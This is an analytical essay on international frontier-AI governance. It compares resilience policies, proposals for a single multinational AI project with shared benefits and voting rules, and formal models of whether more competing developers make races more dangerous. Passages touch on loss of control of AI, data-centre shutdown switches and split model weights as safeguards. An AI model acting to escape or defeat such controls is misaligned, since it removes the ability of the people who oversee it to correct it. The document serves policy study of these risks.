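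Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than impose restrictions. They point to programs that find software vulnerabilities automatically, which have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone can download these programs for free, yet defenders gained from them because defenders could search their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders could. To guard against biological attacks, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials and closer tracking of dangerous substances.

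This is a good argument for wide access, but a weaker one for adding frontier developers. A hospital in Nairobi can protect its computers with a model from Seoul or San Francisco if the supplier allows it. A Kenyan frontier lab would help mainly if foreign suppliers refused service, or if its models had different weaknesses from foreign ones.

### Attacks that move faster than defence

The main objection to relying on resilience is that some attacks may do irreversible damage before anyone can respond. A society can recover from a stolen database or a week without electricity, but it cannot recover in the same way from mass death or a permanent loss of control. Defences against those dangers therefore have to work before the attack or very soon after it begins.

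Timing favours the attacker in some cases. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at the frontier, criminals can download it six months later, and hospitals take 18 months to fix the weaknesses it exposes. The criminals then have a year to exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this, noting that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology, and that AI may upset the balance between attack and defence. They recall a period in the early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The harm was limited, but a similar gap in defences against an engineered virus could cost millions of lives.

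Biological attacks are harder to defend against than software attacks because a company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and injected. That is presumably why the proposals on biological attacks concentrate on stopping attackers from getting materials. This is sensible, but it is a kind of non-proliferation, applied to materials instead of models, and it can also fail if one supplier doesn't check its orders.

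The defences are not in place either. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in its first report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to IISD, a sustainable-development think tank. Defenders could still catch up, but the warning gives little reason to assume they will. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves complain that American policy on resilience has been underwhelming, partly because it requires cooperation among many agencies.

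Their case for spreading capability also depends on AI remaining a fairly normal technology. They sort resilience policies into four groups and think three of them, which include measures such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help whatever happens. The fourth includes more competition, open model releases and wide access to AI for defence. They admit that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend caution and readiness to change course. Such readiness helps less with open releases than with most policies, because a government cannot take back the weights once they are released. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several of their premises, including the expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly.

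The two sides disagree less about what to do soon. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that checks before a model's release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. A delay of a few months is useful only if somebody uses it to strengthen defences. Latecomers have a particular interest in that work because a country with few security specialists and a weak health system will probably be slow to patch its computers or contain an outbreak. The training, testing tools and institutions that their governments have requested would help with both, without creating another frontier developer.

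## The case for central development with shared benefits

Supporters of central development want one project, or very few, to build frontier AI systems. Other countries would give up building them in return for access, money and some say over the project. This would be similar to carbon trading, in which a country can sell the part of its carbon allowance that it does not need.

Such a trade might work, since most latecomer governments have asked for things that don't require their own frontier developer. But most proposals for central development are much more exact about what countries would give up than about what they would receive. A country that sells carbon permits, by contrast, knows both how many tonnes it has given up and what it earns for each.

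### Who may build, and who must stop

The simplest design is a legal monopoly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single high-security laboratory as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Member governments would make cloud companies refuse any training run above 10²⁴ operations. They would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or cheated. Researchers at the laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, look for versions they could prove safe, and move on to stronger systems only if they succeeded. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would stay legal everywhere.

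In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafts a treaty with the same limit, but at first nobody could build above it. The parties would negotiate to create an international agency that would enforce the treaty and study powerful systems. The agency could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The treaty might therefore lead to a central builder later.

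*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, with no central project to build it. People could go on using existing systems. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They set the limit for training at 10²⁴ operations and estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 such chips would need two to four years to reach the limit. The rule would apply to many university laboratories as well as to the giant data centres, which shows how far a ban would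 have to reach.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers four institutions, including a Frontier AI Collaborative. Through it, governments and companies would jointly buy AI systems from existing developers, or build their own, and supply them to countries that the market serves badly. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. The Collaborative would not bar anyone from building AI. Ho and colleagues do suggest that countries could earn access by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI, though they call this idea speculative. Only that condition would make the Collaborative part of a bargain over who may build. Without it, a Collaborative that trained its own models would be one more frontier developer.

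Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes controlling frontier AI development through the supply of chips. His "NPT for AI", named after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let a country import large numbers of the best chips only if an international agency found that it regulated frontier AI properly. A country that passed could still have its own developer. In his fourth proposed institution, which is more centralised, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. If a pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to this partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Belfield stresses that this would not ban private developers. But the best chips go out of date within a few years, so a company that could not buy new ones would soon be limited to smaller models,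 even if the law allowed larger ones.

The most detailed plan comes from the research organisation Forethought and is modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches the treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work.

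The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the trade-off is worthwhile if the project gets far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. People who fear AGI itself may not accept that trade-off.

### What the others would receive

Miotti's treaty covers the sharing of benefits in one sentence of Article VII, in which each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" on measures to ensure that the potential benefits of safe AI are distributed globally. Article II, by contrast, has each party undertake to prohibit systems above the limit. A latecomer would therefore give up something definite and get little in return, only other countries' promise to try to agree on how to share. Article VII specifies no sum, date, fund or recipient. If the parties talked for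 ten years and shared nothing, it would be hard to show that any of them had broken the treaty.

Article VII is no vaguer than the articles on the enforcement agency and on ending the arms race, which also rely on good-faith negotiation. But the ban would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified, while any sharing of benefits would have to wait for talks. A disappointed country could leave with six months' notice if it declared that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. A country with few chips would gain little by leaving, because it could do little of what the ban had prohibited.

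Under MAGIC, members would share the benefits "equitably". Hausenloy and colleagues expect the laboratory's first products to be scientific discoveries, perhaps including a cure for cancer. Discoveries cost almost nothing to pass on to another country, so this part of the proposal is fairly convincing. Members would have to divide money later, when general-purpose systems earned large profits, and the proposal has no formula for that. Equal shares per country, equal shares per person and shares according to need are all defensible, but they would give India very different amounts.

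Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative could offer lower prices, systems that work in neglected languages, training, and help with infrastructure, but they do not say how much of each. They concede that the obstacles to using AI extend far beyond access, and doubt whether the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other development programmes.

In Belfield's partnership, people in the participating countries could use the models through an interface, or a licensed body in each country could hold the weights under supervision. Belfield discusses other countries only in a footnote, giving moral reasons for sharing with the Global South, suggesting that poorer countries might trade their data or their cooperation on safety for benefits, and leaving the terms of any deal to further research.

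Only Forethought specifies how large the payment would be. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would together receive 10% of the project's equity, half split equally among them and half divided by population. They would also get cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would get none of these benefits.

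If 180 countries with a combined population of 7.4 billion qualified, and the project paid out $1 trillion a year, those countries would share $100 billion, or about $13.50 per person. Malawi would receive about $19 per person and India about $7. Nauru, with around 12,000 people, would receive about $23,000 per person, because half the money would be split equally among countries regardless of population. Indian negotiators would immediately object to this, but they would at least have a specific figure to dispute.

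| Design | Access for non-builders | Money | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Discoveries that pass safety checks | An "equitable" share, with no formula | Promised influence, with no voting rule |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Cheaper and better-adapted systems, plus training | No payment | Not settled |
| Miotti's draft treaty | Good-faith talks on sharing | Good-faith talks on sharing | A review conference at least once a year |
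| Belfield's partnership | Use of the models in participating countries, with terms for others left open | No formula | Allies consulted, United States decides |
| Forethought's project | Cheap, restricted use of the models | 10% of equity, by formula | Votes in proportion to equity |

### Who would decide

Nearly all these plans would open membership to many countries but limit control to a small group. Hausenloy and colleagues want every country to be able to join the consortium, and they present influence over AI's direction as a main reason to join. They also want to keep dangerous research away from most members. They would therefore have many countries take part in the ban but restrict participation in the laboratory, whose staff the consortium would choose for expertise and security as well as nationality.

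Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, because it would not risk being outvoted. The allies' influence would come mainly from their ability to leave. The chip supply depends on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, so the United States would lose something if those countries left. Malawi would have less influence because work could continue without it.

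Under Forethought's voting rules, countries outside the founding group would have votes but could never change a result on which the founders agreed. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15%. Countries in good standing would have 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and companies. Votes would follow equity, although companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' combined 67% would be just enough to meet the voting threshold without support from other countries.

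The other founders would have real power over the United States. Any four of the nine could stop a major decision. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If it proves technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards would protect founders such as Canada from an American seizure of the project, but would do nothing directly for countries outside the group, such as Kenya. Forethought admits that such a small group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

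### An answer to both camps

A monopoly would address the fear that risk grows with the number of frontier developers. If ten companies each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.6%. Replacing them with a single project would cut that to 1%, provided that the project was no more dangerous than each company it replaced. It might be more dangerous, because a lone developer could abuse its position. A monopoly would also deal with the unilateralist's curse, since a dangerous release would need the project's approval.

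A single project could also move more slowly. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the laboratory stop work if it cannot prove its systems safe, which would be hard for a company racing against rivals. Protecting the model weights might be easier too. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. He thinks companies are unlikely to reach the top two levels unless governments require and help all of them to do so, because the measures include intrusive vetting and windowless rooms, and staff would leave for competitors with less strict security.

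The package offers latecomers some of the gains without the cost of a frontier training run. It also gives the builder a selfish reason to share. Forethought wants outsiders to profit from the project so that they have less reason to steal its weights or start a reckless competitor. If this works, sharing benefits makes everyone safer, and even a government that doesn't care about fairness might pay for it. I suspect this is the position's most attractive feature, because the other two camps mostly treat equity and safety as competing goals.

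Central development with shared benefits addresses the concerns of people who want few developers more fully than those of latecomer countries. Access and money could satisfy the claim that everyone should benefit from advanced technology, but not the claim to self-determination, because even a country that receives a generous dividend still depends on the builder. Only real power over the project could satisfy that second claim, and these designs offer latecomers more access and money than power.

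### A ban, a builder and a promise

None of this works unless governments can enforce the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues think starting enforcement is fairly easy because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. Keeping the ban in force is harder. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Better algorithms, unlike cheaper chips, let developers do more within a limit on operations. Hausenloy and Miotti therefore want to lower the limit over time. Each reduction would ban some training that had been legal, so more countries would be giving up training they could actually do.

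The ban would also have to cover nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach today's frontier within a couple of years. These rough estimates suggest that more advanced latecomers, such as South Korea or France, could undo a ban within a few years, so the great powers would have good reason to pay them to sign. The great powers would have much less reason to pay countries with no prospect of building frontier AI, although those countries may need the money more.

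The parties must then find a builder they can all accept. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that the United States and China will both champion the consortium, and suggest Singapore as a possible site. Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder. To make China more likely to join, it would also leave Taiwan out of the founding group, despite Taiwan's importance in making chips. It is hard to see why Beijing would stop its own developers and join a project in which Washington held 52% of the votes. If China stayed out and kept building, there would be two frontier projects, and the allied one would have less time to be careful.

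Countries that stop building must also believe that the payments will continue. They would give up their chance to compete at the start, but most of the benefits would come years later, when the builder might no longer need their cooperation. States that remember the nuclear bargain may doubt such a promise. Forethought's switches and divided weights are an unusual attempt to replace trust with physical controls, but only the founders would hold them.

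### Where governments stood by late 2026

No government seems to have adopted any of these designs. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside. Belfield ranked an allied partnership above private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. In January 2026 Forethought wrote that many of the demands other countries might make of the United States were far outside what was then likely, but that this might change if leaders came to believe that AGI was close.

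Official proposals were more modest. Belfield reports that before the 2025 summit in Paris, its organiser, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, money for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a world organisation to set binding standards. He also cites reports from 2024 that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research modelled on CERN. A project of that size could produce a new frontier developer, but it would not give anyone a monopoly.

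Neither the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 nor the organisation that China and its partners founded in July appears to require any country to stop building frontier systems in return for a share of the proceeds.

Governments have imposed some of the bargain's restrictions. Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China, and Japan and the Netherlands have added their own controls. These controls make it harder for some countries to build frontier AI, but do not entitle them to access, money or votes in return.

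## Whether races grow more dangerous as developers are added

The calculations so far held each developer's probability p of causing a catastrophe fixed as the number of developers grew. In a race, adding developers may change p. If finishing first brings an advantage, a new competitor gives every other developer a reason to hurry, so the existing developers may become more dangerous even if the newcomer never harms anyone. Supporters of a single project rely on this reasoning when they argue that a developer without rivals could slow down without being overtaken.

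Nobody can rerun the race to advanced AI with different numbers of competitors, so most of the evidence comes from formal models. In most of these models, extra developers increase the danger, but under conditions that many latecomers would not meet.

### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

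- Capability, c, is its skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety, s, is its level of precaution. The team chooses it, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Enmity, e, is how much the team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, extra teams can increase the danger only through haste, not through separate accidents.

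The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by rising from the least skilled to the most skilled. If μ is 5, dropping them gains it only a fifth as much as that rise in skill would.

Each team picks the level of safety that suits it best, given what the others do. The result depends on what the teams know about each other.

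Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous by ε, but that matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en). This gives

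disaster risk = 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ ≥ en

Adding teams gives each one less reason to be careful. A team in a field of five expects its own precautions to matter only one time in five, while cutting them helps it overtake the others as much as it would in a smaller field.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the more capable teams are more careful, because they are likely to win anyway. Write k for e(n − 1) + 1. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/k, or complete safety if c is at least k. Averaging over the possible winners gives

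disaster risk = 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k), if μ < k

disaster risk = kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ), if μ ≥ k

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is how careful the leader can afford to be, up to complete safety. Averaging over the possible gaps gives

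disaster risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), if μ ≥ e

If μ is less than e, the last term drops out. The table applies these formulas with enmity at 0.5.

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

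These percentages are not forecasts, and the comparisons between columns are more useful than the levels. The risks are so high when haste gives a team a large advantage because, in the model, a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

When μ is 1, five teams are more dangerous than two whatever they know. When μ is 5 and teams know only their own capability, five teams are safer than two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams with low capability take risks in this case, and a larger field is less likely to have a winner of low capability. With two teams, a team takes risks if its capability is below 1.5, and the chance that both are below 1.5 is 9%. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3, but the winner takes risks only if all five teams are below it, which happens 7.8% of the time. Even then, the most capable of five teams tends to be closer to the threshold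 than the most capable of two, so its average risk is a sixth instead of a third. Multiplying the chance that the winner takes risks by its average risk gives the table's figures of 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

This exception should give latecomers only limited reassurance. When a race between two teams is compared with a race between five at this level of enmity, the exception appears only if μ is above about 3.8, which means skill has to matter nearly four times as much as everything a team could gain by dropping its precautions. It also disappears when teams know each other's capabilities, and frontier developers learn a good deal about their rivals from published models and test results.

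Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. With μ at 1 and all capabilities public, five teams with enmity of 0.1 face a 22% risk of disaster, compared with 42% for two teams with enmity of 0.5. Two governments that see each other's success as disastrous could therefore run a more dangerous race than five that trust each other fairly well. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and agreement on common aims.

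### How close the runner-up is

When capabilities are public, the number of teams affects the risk only by changing the leader's advantage over the second-best team. With μ at 1, that advantage averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five, because five random draws from the same range tend to fall closer together than two. But most latecomers start well behind the leaders, so their capabilities are not random draws from the same range.

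Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The gap of 0.3 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.2 leaves the risk at 40%. If the third team's capability is 0.8 instead, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 80%. Helping the existing runner-up reach 0.8 also raises the risk to 80%, without adding a team.

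A count of frontier developers can therefore mislead in both directions. A national programme that is years behind may add a developer, on a loose definition, without making the leaders hurry. A shipment of chips that brings the second-best developer level with the best adds no developer and could make the race far more dangerous. On this model, policies that help China or a rich coalition catch up would need more scrutiny than policies that help Malawi or Laos get started. (A newcomer that leapt far ahead of everybody would make the race safer, since it could afford to be careful, but few latecomers are likely to do that.)

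This reassurance is limited because capabilities in the model never change, whereas a programme that is far behind today may buy chips, copy published methods or steal model weights. It also depends on the leaders knowing that the newcomer is weak. If teams know only their own capability, each one's safety level depends on the number of rivals, because any rival might turn out to be strong. A latecomer that keeps its capability secret could then put pressure on the leaders even if it is weak.

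Developers who fall behind may also behave differently from leaders. This model captures that only in part, since the runner-up's willingness to gamble forces the leader to cut corners.

### One reckless team is enough to win

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* calculate their best strategy. Real organisations may instead copy whatever seems to work for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of teams that race in groups over many rounds and tend to imitate strategies that earn more.

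A safe team pays for precautions in every round. An unsafe team skips them and works v times as fast, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Some teams start out safe and become unsafe once they see a rival skipping precautions. The winner takes a large prize, and teams also share a smaller income in each round.

If the prize is close enough to dwarf the income from each round, the teams are better off as a group when all of them are safe, provided that

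p > 1 − 1/v

Imitation, however, leads them to safety only if

p > 1 − 1/(NHv)

N is the number of teams in a race and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Han and colleagues call the range between these limits the dilemma zone, because teams there tend to become reckless even though all of them would do better by being cautious. If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, the zone begins at a 33% risk of a setback, whatever the number of teams. It ends at 78% with two teams and 94% with five. The same formula gives 88% for three.

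This happens because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. Four careful companies cannot keep caution the norm if an unsafe fifth company wins and the others copy it.

The lower limit is a poor guide to catastrophes because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the teams earn. By that measure, a 20% risk falls into what they call the innovation zone, where recklessness is supposedly best for everyone. That may be sensible if the worst outcome is a failed company, but not if it is mass death, since people outside the race would bear most of the loss. If we count those people, the range in which society wants caution but racing produces recklessness probably starts far below 33%. The upper limit is more informative because it concerns what teams do, and it is the one that rises as teams are added.

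The result also depends on how near the finish seems. If it seems far off, teams care more about the income from each round, and safe strategies do much better. The dilemma zone still grows with the number of teams, but teams in it are now more cautious than is good for them collectively. Companies that expect to build human-level AI within a few years are closer to the case where the finish seems near.

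Light inspections do not help much when the prize is near. In the model, an unsafe team that gets caught loses its income for that round and, in one variant, for many later rounds. Neither penalty changes the limits of the early dilemma zone, because the prize is much larger than the lost income. A regulator would have to threaten the prize itself, for example by barring a reckless developer from selling its most advanced system.

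### A rule that binds everyone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between companies. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its compute to devote to making its systems more capable. Working faster ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger.

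Developers hurry for two reasons. First, they compete for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning at its rivals' expense. Second, a catastrophe at any developer destroys everyone's stake, but each developer considers only the danger to its own stake when it speeds up. Gan calls this second problem the hazard externality.

A developer will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger to make up for the lost time and the worse odds. With N developers racing, the minimum reduction is

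Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The monthly discount rate r measures how much a developer dislikes waiting. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much each month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Under a common rule, a speed limit that binds every developer, only r remains, because nobody can gain a lead and the rule accounts for everyone's losses.

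In Gan's main scenario, r is 0.25% a month, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A racing developer will delay another month only if doing so reduces the hazard by at least 5.0% when there are two developers, 8.3% when there are three, and 10.6% when there are four. The figure for three developers is 33 times what the common rule requires.

| Situation | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
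|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing developers, with κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, halving the value of a head start reduces risk slightly more than removing one of the three developers, so the intensity of the race matters as well as the number of competitors. The risk is the same with four developers as with five only because both cases reach the model's limit, where 5% of compute is reserved for safety and none is left for customers.

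Gan based these probabilities on a scenario rather than estimating them from data. He took the 75% for three developers and the 18-month takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, the share assumed for full speed. The figures for two and four developers follow from the model and these inputs. If the starting figure is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers the risk substantially, to 3.8%.

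The 6% also depends on a very strict rule that would nearly stop capability research and stretch the takeoff period to almost six years. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%, not far below the figure for two racing developers. Companies and governments that would accept a one-year delay might refuse a four-year one.

Unlike countries sharing a compute budget, each developer added in Gan's model brings its own compute, so the industry's total grows. In the main version, Gan also assumes that the combined hazard at any given speed does not depend on the number of developers, which isolates the effect of racing but leaves out independent failures. In another version, each developer adds a fixed hazard of its own. Developers may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with each addition from one developer to five.

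With three developers, removing the contest would cut the risk from 75% to 12%, even if each developer still didn't count all the danger its own research creates. If the contest continued but each developer had to count all of that danger, the risk would be 33%. Either change lowers the risk a lot because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects.

If every developer published its capability findings fully and immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier. No developer could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of pushing the shared frontier forward. In the model, they then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them.

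This seems to support open release, but real publication would be slower and less complete than in the model. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month lead, and one that holds back its best work still has a private reason to race. Gan notes that findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by losing control of AI, so it excludes an attack by a terrorist who uses published findings to make a pathogen. Publication might therefore reduce the pressure to race while making misuse easier.

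Voluntary restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule. If one of the three slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls and outside audits but does not limit speed. Even if audits led all three developers to spend 25% of their compute on safety, they would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% under the same safety spending and a common rule.

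### Dividing a fixed pool

Under a compute budget, newcomers could not bring their own chips, so any compute they received would have to come from another developer's share. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) fits this case better than the other models because it examines what happens when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources.

Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When more firms divide the same total resources, each devotes a larger share of its own to speed, so total speed and the risk of doom both rise.

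This is the most direct theoretical argument against dividing a compute budget more equally. Unlike a fixed total of carbon emissions, a fixed total of compute becomes more dangerous when more competitors share it. But the argument concerns firms that are all trying to win the race, and a country that used its share to run hospital software or train a small language model would not be competing with them.

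Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. With fewer firms, the expected value is positive. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

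A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner if it goes well, and everybody loses 10 in a catastrophe. If the others race and the risk is 60%, a firm that stays out expects to lose 6. If joining gives the firm an even chance of winning but raises the risk to 70%, the firm expects to lose 7 from catastrophe and gain 1.5 from winning, a net loss of 5.5. The firm therefore does better by joining, even though this makes the world more dangerous and everybody would be better off if nobody raced.

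The critical number of competitors also determines whether extra resources make the race safer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, it may also improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then afford to spend more on both speed and safety. In a crowded race, extra resources make doom more likely. Cutting the total compute budget could therefore raise the risk if only a few developers were competing, but might reduce it if there were many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

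That advice favours incumbents, but in the model a new public project that put safety ahead of speed could also lower the overall risk, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Firms also become more careful when a competitor convincingly commits to going slowly. A multinational project of the kind proposed for "bridge powers" might be such a project if its members accepted that it would often come second. Members of a project founded to end dependence on American and Chinese companies would find that hard to accept, since they want to keep up with the frontier.

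### Rivals who can watch and respond

In most of these models, developers choose a strategy once and stick to it, but real companies can speed up or slow down whenever a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1.

Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than the firms can go. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. "Pacing" firms stay level with safety knowledge and take no risk.

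The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that danger in a single figure, the effective hazard, and compare it with two limits:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still stable and an all-out race is not.

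With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances at 0.9 instead of 0.5, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at a much lower level of danger. Better safety research makes systems safer and also reduces what developers lose by waiting.

The middle range is probably the most important for governments. In this range, both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to keep racing can't achieve that by slowing down alone. An agreement might work without heavy penalties, because it would mainly have to change what each firm expects the other to do.

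Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if L is short enough, at least when the hazard can never exceed the upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so they can use information only to decide when to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too, and that threat discourages the rival from starting. Allowing firms to respond seems more realistic for companies that release several models a year, though less so if one secret breakthrough could decide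 the race.

The effect of closeness between developers also differs between models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two exactly equal teams abandon all precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety knowledge may wait for its rival to catch up, and then both proceed at a safe speed. Parity is therefore dangerous when the winner of a single contest takes everything, but it can support restraint when rivals expect to keep competing and can see each other's actions.

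The model includes only two firms, so it cannot show what adding a third would do. One guess is that a third firm might make restraint harder to sustain, because each firm would have to watch two rivals and a single firm's cheating could restart the race.

### Which assumptions carry the result

In most models with more than two competitors, adding a developer with a real chance of winning makes the others less careful if finishing first brings a large reward and caution slows development. The clearest exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than haste.

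Both models assume that each added developer has a real chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range, and Gan gives every developer the same compute and technology, so adding a developer means adding a serious rival. The models therefore give reason to worry about a well-funded coalition that joins the leaders, or about help that lets the second-best developer draw level, but not about a country that gets enough compute to train useful systems while staying well behind the frontier.

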